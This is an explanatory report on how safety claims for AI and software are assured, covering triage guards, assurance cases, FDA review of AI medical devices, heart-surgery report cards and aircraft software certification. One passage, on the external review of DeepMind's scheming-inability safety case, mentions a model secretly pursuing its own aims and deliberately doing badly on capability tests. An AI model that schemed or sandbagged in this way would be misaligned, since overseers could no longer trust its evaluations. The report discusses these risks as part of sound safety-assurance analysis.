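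The triage tool could have a guard too. A few lines of ordinary code could stop the tool from giving a low urgency level to anyone whose blood pressure or oxygen reading is outside set limits, and engineers could check every combination of readings. But some people with a life-threatening illness arrive with normal readings. The guard would support the narrower claim that the tool never gives a low urgency level to a patient with dangerous vital signs, and the hospital would still need test results for everyone else.

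### When there is no simpler guard

Some systems have no simple guard. A guard for a self-driving car needs the locations of pedestrians, and finding them from cameras and other sensors generally takes machine learning. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications and predictions would have made the same mistake.

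Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a second AI system of a different design, with conventional emergency braking as a backup to both. The braking is crude and does not cover every hazard, but the second system should reduce how often it is needed. They caution that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures were independent, and a scene that causes one to fail may well cause the other to fail.

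General-purpose language models are even harder to guard. Guardrails inside a model are subject to the model's own misunderstandings, and an outside guard would need to understand both the request and its context. When ordinary software can check the answer, as with a timetable or some computer code, it does not matter how the model produced it. Software usually cannot check medical advice. A person can review it, but people who supervise automation, including the triage nurse, tend either to ignore the automation or to trust it completely.

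Applied strictly, this view would keep a lot of useful technology out of use. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may expect self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, and no existing test could show that. Yet Waymo's cars have had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over hundreds of millions of miles. That is good evidence for a more modest claim about safety, and gathering it did not require anyone to understand every weight in a network.

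The view therefore holds up best for the claims it was meant for, where failures must be extremely rare. For lesser risks, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that properly designed statistical testing may be enough, though they say typical AI benchmarks do not qualify. If a failure could be catastrophic and no guard is available, the defensible options are to restrict what the system does or not to use it, however well written the assurance case is.

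### Scoring process and outcomes side by side

Few organisations have the staff to build a full assurance case for every AI tool. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University offer something closer to a marking scheme. They surveyed existing tools for responsible AI and concluded that few examined both process and outcomes, covered a system's whole life cycle, or had evidence that they worked.

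Their framework, published in January 2026, has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a scoring grid and a template for the final report. The grid follows a system from the business idea to monitoring after release. Each topic has one row for process and another for outcome, with four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, when the topic is whether a tool suits the organisation, the process row covers whether the team studied how staff do the job now, and the outcome row covers whether the tool fits their work. A team could score well on process and badly on outcome, which a single score would hide.

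The researchers developed the grid while trying it out. They shaped the first version partly through interviews with four people behind the document-tagging tool. After noticing gaps, they revised the questions before interviewing seven people about the housing tool. They also gave two outside experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

The interviews revealed problems that a test score would not have shown. Managers had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, and one of its designers said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member wanted to know how the model affected people downstream but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that model, so some knowledge of the early decisions had been lost. Kim and colleagues reasonably conclude that assessors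 should start early, while people still remember their decisions and can easily change them.

However, the trials hardly tested the outcome half. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, and they interviewed nobody from the communities that the tools affected. Both experts liked the framework, but the researchers found them through personal and professional contacts, and neither had used it. Nobody has yet followed organisations to see whether acting on the recommendations leads to better systems. The trials provide decent evidence that the interviews can uncover organisational problems, but almost no evidence that a high score predicts fewer errors.

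### Arguing for a fixed conclusion

A more basic weakness of assurance cases is that their writers usually know the conclusion before they start. A vendor that wants to sell a triage tool will look for evidence that it is safe, and may stop looking once the document seems convincing. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has raised this objection for years. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other criticisms of safety cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible one. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a case free of this bias.

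The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). His report also described a "culture of paper safety", according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*.

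One remedy is to keep a record of every objection, including rejected ones. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording why somebody raised or dismissed each objection, what they assumed, and how serious it would be if true. A reviewer can then check the reasoning and reopen the question if an assumption changes. But a vendor could fill the record with weak objections that are easy to answer, so the number it has answered means very little.

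Language models could look for objections with less effort, but the results depend on the instructions. One prompt in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) has a model look for problems in a case and then for possible defeaters. If the model finds no problems, the prompt lets it skip the rest and describe why the case is perfect, a habit reviewers need to avoid.

A more demanding remedy is to have outsiders write a counter-case, an argument that the evidence does not justify using the system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes three that reviewers wrote in response to Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims in secret. In one, the reviewers pointed out that the tests were narrow, that some were less independent than their number suggested, and that nobody had ruled out the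 model deliberately doing badly on them. They added that tests of behaviour alone cannot give enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision.

The hospital could do the same on a smaller scale by finding an emergency doctor who had no part in choosing the triage tool and asking them to argue against buying it. The doctor might start with the patients who deteriorate in the seventh hour, because the vendor's definition of a dangerous error excludes them.

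## How medicine tests and monitors AI devices

Hospitals rarely have to make their own case that a medicine is safe, because a regulator has already reviewed one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both drugs and AI devices, but most AI devices reach hospitals with far less evidence about patient outcomes than drugs do.

### Why people can rely on a tablet

Since 1962, US law has required companies to show that a new drug is both safe and effective before they sell it. The evidence usually comes from large randomised trials. Researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. They also name the main outcome in advance, so they cannot search afterwards for whichever measure improved.

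A trial's figures are reliable only if the trial was run properly. A doctor could invent patients or quietly drop the ones who did badly. The rules of good clinical practice therefore require a written protocol, consent from each patient, approval by an ethics committee, and records that an inspector can compare with the hospital's own. These requirements give people a reason to believe the trial's figures, such as its death counts, but don't show that the drug works.

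Manufacturing rules deal with a different gap, between the tablets used in a trial and those sold later. The trial used tablets from a few batches, while patients will take tablets from thousands of later ones, and the company cannot test them all because testing destroys them. The rules of good manufacturing practice make the company control its ingredients, equipment and cleaning, test samples from each batch, and investigate anything unusual. As long as the process stays the same, the trial result still applies to the tablets on sale. Software is easy to copy exactly, but vendors keep changing it, so a trial result may not apply to later versions.

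### The heart drugs that passed the wrong test

A well-run trial can still measure the wrong thing. Deaths take a long time to accumulate, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, which they expect to track survival. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very well. The FDA had approved both for serious rhythm disorders, and many doctors also gave them to heart attack survivors who felt no symptoms, to try to prevent sudden death.

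The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs prevented it. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats had largely disappeared, so everyone in the comparison had already done well on the surrogate. Of these patients, 755 received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 on the placebo (3.5%) had died. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989. They continued with another drug, moricizine, but stopped that too in 1991, after extra deaths in the first two weeks of treatment and no sign of a later benefit.

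The extra beats were probably more a sign of a damaged heart than the cause of death, and the drugs could themselves set off fatal rhythms. A surrogate is reliable only if the treatment affects survival mainly through it. Cardiologists had good evidence that untreated patients with extra beats were more likely to die, but they could not infer from this what would happen when a drug removed the beats. Accuracy scores for AI are also surrogates and have the same weakness.

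### How AI devices reach the US market

Device companies have three main routes to the US market, and the evidence the FDA expects depends on the route.

| Route | What the company has to show | Evidence from patients |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market | Often only stored records, sometimes none |
| De Novo | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk is safe and effective under suitable controls | Usually some clinical data |
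| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective | Normally clinical studies |

IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, though the agency warns that the list is not comprehensive. On an earlier list of 1,247 devices, 1,195 (96%) had come through 510(k) clearance, the easiest route to market, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

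Clearance by similarity makes sense for many products. If new software measures the same bone on the same kind of X-ray as an existing program, a trial with thousands of patients would cost a lot and teach doctors very little. But the earlier device, called the predicate, may itself have been cleared for its similarity to a still older one. If nobody tested the oldest device on patients, the later ones may lack that evidence too. Small losses of accuracy can also add up over generations, even if each device is about as good as the one before it.

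The tests companies report vary a lot. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 8.6% of the devices it covered were tested in a formal clinical trial and 68.6% on existing patient data. For the other 22.8%, companies reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to the predicate device.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for trials of every AI device, in any specialty, that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. It could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Most of those trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, and only three had a main endpoint that patients would care about directly, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live normally. Nearly three-quarters of the trials enrolled 500 people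 or fewer, and companies sponsored 32 of the 34.

Abulibdeh and colleagues conclude that the FDA has authorised AI devices much faster than anyone has tested their effects on patients. This is broadly right, but their headline figure includes many devices that sharpen a scan or measure an organ, and nobody would expect a mortality trial for those. It could also miss trials that doctors ran after a device went on sale, because the researchers found trials mainly through registration numbers in FDA summaries.

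### A sepsis model outside its developer's tests

One of the best-known failures of medical AI involved a product that had gone through none of these routes. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built a model that warns staff when a hospital patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021.

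They examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the model's scores with whether each patient later developed sepsis, which happened in 2,552 stays. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. It still flagged 6,971 stays (18%), and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

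Doctors had already recognised many of the cases that the model caught. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each one the alert might have helped.

Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it, and that the researchers had not. Tuning the threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC. A better objection is that Wong and colleagues studied only one hospital system, and the model may have done better elsewhere.

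In 2022 Epic revised the model to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. Epic also made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Using those orders as an input was a serious flaw, because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. In 2024 another Michigan team tested the older version on about 77,000 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.62 using all scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but fell to about the level of guessing using only scores from before doctors had begun to act.

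The FDA authorised a different company's AI sepsis tool through the De Novo route in April 2024, but it had not reviewed Epic's model. The Epic case is therefore poor evidence about how well FDA review works. It is much better evidence that a developer's own accuracy figures can turn out wrong in a new hospital, and that this can go unnoticed for years if nobody outside the company checks.

### Recalls and missing clinical tests

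Recalls of FDA-cleared devices give some idea of how often something goes wrong. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They classified each device by the evidence in its public FDA summary: no clinical validation, a test on existing data, or a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time.

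Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some of them several times, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, which accounted for 109 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

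Clinical tests may have prevented many of these recalls, but the comparison cannot establish that. The FDA's list includes whole scanners and laboratory instruments that happen to contain AI, and 27 of the recalls were for physical or biochemical hazards, which are unlikely to come from an algorithm. If companies more often get such machines cleared without clinical tests, the machines would raise the unvalidated group's recall rate for reasons unrelated to AI.

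Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead these companies to launch too early. Large companies may also find more faults because they sell more units and have more staff to investigate complaints. A small company might never recall software that misses tumours if no one notices the misses. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

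Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require prospective tests or issue clearances that expire unless the company produces confirming data. An expiring clearance seems more practical for moderate-risk devices, because hospitals could start using a promising tool early and the company could no longer sell it if it never collected the evidence. This would work only if the FDA were willing to withdraw a product that doctors had come to depend on.

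### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial provided the kind of evidence that AI devices usually lack. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI estimated the risk of cancer from each mammogram. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

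In earlier results, radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers without more false alarms, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). But the number of cancers found is also a surrogate measure, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding those leads only to needless treatment.

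The main endpoint was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, and fewer of them would suggest that screening had caught dangerous tumours in time. The researchers set out to show that AI support was not much worse than double reading, which they defined as a rate no more than 20% higher. This design, called a non-inferiority trial, suits a technology whose main attraction is that it saves work.

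Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%. The press release's claim that AI support reduced these cancers by 12% is too strong, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

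Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The difference was statistically significant, but most of it came from extra detections. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Even with 93 interval cancers in the AI group, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 78%. Some of the 76 extra cancers may be ones that the next screening round would have found anyway, and a few may never have needed treatment. Following the women through later rounds should help to settle this.

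The interval cancers also included fewer large tumours (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the aggressive types (43 compared with 59). These numbers are small but encouraging. The results are good evidence that a screening programme like Sweden's can use this system to save radiologists' time without missing more cancers. They are weaker evidence for other places, since the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years.

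None of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found took place solely in one country outside the United States, so they evidently missed MASAI, which tested an FDA-cleared system, Transpara. The real number of trials must therefore be higher than 34, but even if it were twice that, about 95% of devices would have no trial.

### Certifying the developer instead of the product

MASAI took almost five years from the first patient to the final results, and most software changes many times in that period. The FDA has tried to deal with this by evaluating developers. In 2017 it launched a pilot programme called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert, and picked nine companies from more than 100 applicants. The nine included Apple, Fitbit, Samsung, Roche and Verily, a health company owned by Google's parent.

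Under the plan, the FDA would assess a whole company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". A company that did well could put low-risk software on the market without a review and get a faster review for riskier products. In return, it would keep collecting data on how its products performed in use and share the data with the agency.

Supporters reasonably argued that a company with good engineers and honest incident reports would probably handle each new version well. But nobody knew whether an appraisal could identify such companies, a problem familiar from research on hospital accreditation. The FDA planned to find out by comparing its appraisals with ordinary reviews of the same products. Critics also doubted that the FDA could legally certify companies in place of products, and in 2018 three US senators, including Elizabeth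 Warren, asked the agency what authority it had to do so.

In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot and reported that it could not implement the approach under existing law. US device law requires the agency to decide whether a particular device is safe and effective, or equivalent to another, and has no category for a trusted company. The FDA had tried to fit the pilot into the De Novo route, but few suitable products came forward. It also could not require participants to supply the information it needed for the appraisals. The agency said Congress would have to change the law to allow a new approach of this kind.

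The pilot therefore failed to answer its main question, and Pre-Cert may still be a good idea. Apart from its legal difficulties, the pilot would have been a poor test of whether an appraisal can spot a careless company, because all nine participants were volunteers and most were well known and well funded.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to approve predetermined change control plans. A company submits a plan with its device and, once the FDA has agreed to it, can make the changes it describes without a new application. The plan lists the changes the company intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

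For the triage tool, a plan might allow the vendor to retrain the model every year on recent patients. The vendor would promise to test each new version on cases left out of its training data, and to keep the old version if the new one missed critically ill patients more often. The plan could not cover extending the tool from adults to children, which would need a new review.

Such a plan combines process and outcome evidence better than Pre-Cert would have done. The FDA approves a procedure for only one product, and the procedure ends with a measurable test. How well this works depends on how demanding the test is, and a few hundred cases would be far too few to rule out rare but dangerous errors. The FDA also has to trust the company to run the test properly, so it still needs inspections.

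### Judging generative AI like a trainee doctor

Change plans work best when a company can predict what its product will do. This is much harder with generative AI, which produces text or images in response to almost any request. As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

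In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices. The paper is a set of 26 questions for the public, not draft guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The agency suggests sorting devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. It also suggests a "competency assessment" loosely based on doctors' training. According to Katten, a law firm, a device would first be tested on benchmarks outside the clinic, much like a medical student taking exams, and its competency would then be confirmed in clinical use.

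Nobody can test a general medical AI assistant on every question a patient might ask, and medical schools don't test doctors on every disease either. Exams work for people partly because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain the treatment of sepsis can almost certainly read a thermometer. A language model may do well on a hard task and fail at an easier one, so a good exam result is much weaker evidence about untested tasks than it would be for a person.

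In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include device makers, asks the FDA to drop broad claims of competency and test specific tasks, such as gathering information from the patient or recognising when a case needs urgent attention. It also wants evaluators to record where a system is unreliable. The argument is sound, though the Chamber's members stand to gain from narrower tests. However, a device that answers open-ended questions will not stay within the listed tasks.

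The Chamber also warns against sharp boundaries between risk categories, because companies may design products to fall just inside the easier category. It asks the FDA to consider errors in both directions, since a tool that sends too many people to hospital also does harm. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

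The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company does more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The monitoring would have to cover the underlying general-purpose model as well as the company's own product, since a change to the model could alter how the device behaves.

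This trade is risky at present. Companies must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but when an AI tool misses a tumour and the doctor agrees with it, the case looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. To detect these errors, someone has to compare the tool's outputs with what later happened to patients, as Wong and colleagues did, and few hospitals do this routinely. In September 2025, the FDA was still asking the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use.

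The FDA will need some time to finish its guidance on AI devices. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 include a first draft of guidance on generative AI. They also include the final version of its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which has been in draft since January 2025.

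### When states published surgeons' death rates

If regulators come to rely more on how AI devices perform after sale, patients and hospitals will want to see the results. For heart surgery, some states already began publishing results in the early 1990s. New York and Pennsylvania reported death rates for coronary bypass operations by hospital and by surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse than they deserved.

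In New York, the adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, and many people credited the report cards. But surgeons can lower their death rates by operating better or by choosing healthier patients, and it is impossible to fully separate the two by counting deaths among patients who had surgery.

The adjustment accounts only for illness that appears in the data. Suppose an average surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and ten frail ones, each with a 15% risk. The surgeon can expect 3.3 deaths. If the state's formula captures only part of the ten patients' frailty and puts their risk at 8%, it predicts 2.6 deaths, and the surgeon looks 27% worse than average. The surgeon could look average without improving by turning those ten patients away.

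In 2003 the economists David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite avoided this problem by using Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to follow all elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. This group includes the frail patients whom surgeons avoid, who can be missing from surgical statistics. The researchers then compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with changes over the same years in states without them.

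After the two states began publishing report cards, their bypass patients were healthier before surgery than they would otherwise have been. More heart attack patients had bypass surgery, but the increase was among the healthier ones. Sicker patients had more heart failure and repeat heart attacks, and care cost more overall. The one benefit was that sicker patients became more likely to go to the better hospitals. On balance, Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients, at least in the short run.

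Other researchers disagree. In 1998 Eric Peterson and colleagues reported that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among elderly New Yorkers between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. They also found no sign that more New Yorkers were having to leave the state for surgery. But the death rates in their study cover only people who had the operation, so they could miss the harm that Dranove and colleagues found. The longer-term effects may also have been better, as hospitals had time to learn from their results and the states improved their formulas.

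A hospital with a published error rate for its triage tool would have the same incentive as the surgeons. It could improve the rate by no longer using the tool for elderly patients with several illnesses, but those patients would wait just as long as before, or longer. The remedy is to count as Dranove and colleagues did, by following everyone who arrives at the emergency department, including patients the tool never assessed.

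## How aviation certifies aircraft software

States can publish surgeons' death rates because enough patients die for the rates to be informative. Aviation regulators want failures that could bring down an airliner to be extremely rare, which means nobody could measure how often they happen before the aircraft enters service. So regulators rely mainly on evidence of how companies develop their software, and on investigating what later goes wrong.

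### One failure in a billion hours

US and European rules require any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives one explanation of the figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 kinds of failure to prevent. If each kind happens at most once in a billion hours, such fleets will average no more than one catastrophe in their lifetimes. Some fleets now have thousands of aircraft. On the same assumptions, fleets of 5,000 could average about 50 catastrophes each, but regulators have kept the figure.

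Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that no practical test could confirm the reliability required of life-critical software. In their example, the limit is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Ten copies running day and night would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce one failure.

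They also examined two possible shortcuts, one of which is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. As with a second AI system in a self-driving car, this helps greatly only if the failures are independent. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that very reliable versions fail independently would take as much testing as measuring the whole system's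 reliability directly.

Butler and Finelli concluded that regulators would have to relax the target or stop trying to confirm it by experiment. Regulators kept the target without experimental proof that software meets it. Mass use eventually gave Waymo a meaningful injury rate, but it helps little in confirming the target for aircraft software. The world's airlines make about 40 million flights a year, averaging roughly two hours each, so they would need more than 35 years to fly the three billion failure-free hours required.

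### From a requirement to a test

Regulators look at how a company developed its aircraft software rather than measuring the software's failure rate. The usual guidance is DO-178C, which manufacturers, regulators and other experts finished writing in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart accept it as a way to comply with their rules, but they certify software only as part of a whole aircraft.

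The manufacturer first works out what would happen if each function stopped, behaved wrongly or activated when it shouldn't. The severity of the worst effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet. For some objectives, someone who didn't do the work must check it. The objective counts below come from Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools.

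| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives | Of these, with independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot fly on and land safely | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous: the crew may be unable to do its job reliably | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major: a smaller loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 |

Level D, for minor effects, has far fewer objectives, and Level E has none.

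Suppose an aircraft's cargo hold has an automatic fire extinguisher that must discharge if both smoke detectors go off or if the crew presses a button. The software team turns this system requirement into more detailed ones, such as how often to read the detectors and how long a signal must last. Programmers then write the code. Reviewers check that every requirement has code that implements it and that all the code serves a requirement, so nobody can add an extra function unnoticed.

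Testers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. There are three conditions here and eight combinations of them, but four tests are enough:

| Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Crew button | Extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Smoke | Not pressed | Discharges |
| Clear | Smoke | Not pressed | Stays off |
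| Smoke | Clear | Not pressed | Stays off |
| Smoke | Clear | Pressed | Discharges |

Only detector 1 differs between the first two tests, so it must have caused the change in the result. The first and third tests isolate detector 2 in the same way, and the last two isolate the button. The testers also record which parts of the code ran. If some part never ran, either a requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

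All four tests would pass even if a real fire could start in a corner within range of only one detector. DO-178C covers whether the code meets its requirements, and leaves it to others to make sure that those requirements are safe. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the safety argument that DO-178C implies but never states. They found that it depends fundamentally on the system requirements and a separate safety assessment.

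### Whether the method works

By 2011, according to Rushby, investigators had not blamed software error for any crash in passenger service. A software-based warning system had also largely ended accidents in which crews lost track of where they were and flew sound aircraft into the ground. These accidents had once accounted for half of all aviation deaths. The record was much better than Butler and Finelli had feared when they predicted increasingly frequent disasters unless design and verification methods changed greatly.

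It is harder to say how much credit DO-178C deserves. Rushby also points to thorough accident investigation, companies with long experience, and aircraft that resemble each other and change slowly. There is no public data on how many faults remain in Level A software or whether it has fewer than Level B software.

The levels are hard to justify. Level A allows a hundredth of Level B's failure rate but adds only two objectives and 12 independent checks. None of the objectives measures a failure rate. *Scientific Certification*, a set of slides by Rushby, describes the approach as showing "how hard we've tried", with little evidence that trying harder works better. One defence is that each objective makes it more likely that the software has no faults, and software without faults never fails. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument for extending a test record to a growing fleet starts from the same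 idea. But nobody has measured how much any objective raises the likelihood that software has no faults.

This gap causes problems when a company wants to replace a DO-178C test with a newer technique. The company may do so if the technique serves the same purpose, but the document seldom states the purpose. The four extinguisher tests, for example, exercise the code, force the team to write detailed requirements and expose code that nobody asked for. A replacement that only exercised the code thoroughly could look equivalent but lack the other two benefits.

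### Learning from accidents and near misses

Aviation makes up for some of this uncertainty by studying its failures closely. Under international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline and the manufacturer. The Board can only recommend changes, but the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners to inspect or repair an aircraft by a deadline or stop flying it.

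Investigators learn about near misses only if someone reports them. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

The FAA responded by setting up a confidential reporting system in 1976. NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish pilots, and its staff remove names before sharing what they learn from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The reports are good for finding hazards but cannot show how common those hazards are, since a rise in reports may mean only that more people are reporting.

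Accidents are now rare. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in six million. Those accidents killed 244 people on board. A single Air India crash in June 2025 killed nearly as many, 241 on board, so one year's death toll is a poor measure of whether flying has become safer.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

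The FAA does not have the staff to check every document for a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to check on its behalf. Rushby wrote in 2011 that this could look like a conflict of interest, but that insiders may know their systems better than outsiders and the arrangement allows much more checking. The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, exposed weaknesses in this arrangement and in the aircraft's safety assessment.

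The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. At first, MCAS acted only if the wings met the air at a steep angle and the aircraft was manoeuvring hard. In 2016 Boeing extended it to slower flight, where a steep angle alone was enough, and let it move the tail about four times as far. MCAS took the angle from a single sensor, and it could act again after the pilot countered it.

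Boeing rated an unwanted activation as hazardous at worst, not catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. This rating made the single sensor acceptable, since the rules forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. Boeing tested its assumption about pilots in a simulator by moving the tail, but left out the alarms that a broken sensor would also set off. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulation and had called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not report this to the FAA.

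In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a false reading. The plane's flight-control software, MCAS, responded by pushing the nose down more than 20 times while the crew dealt with several other warnings. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157. Bloomfield and Rushby classify both crashes as system failures, in which parts that meet their requirements combine in a way nobody foresaw. MCAS met its requirements, so tracing its code back to them would not have revealed the danger.

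The people at the FAA who decided what training pilots needed did not know that Boeing had changed MCAS to work at low speed. They let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and did not require simulator sessions. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training. The transport department's inspector general found that some FAA test-flight staff had known about the change, but key certification engineers had not. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA's training group. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

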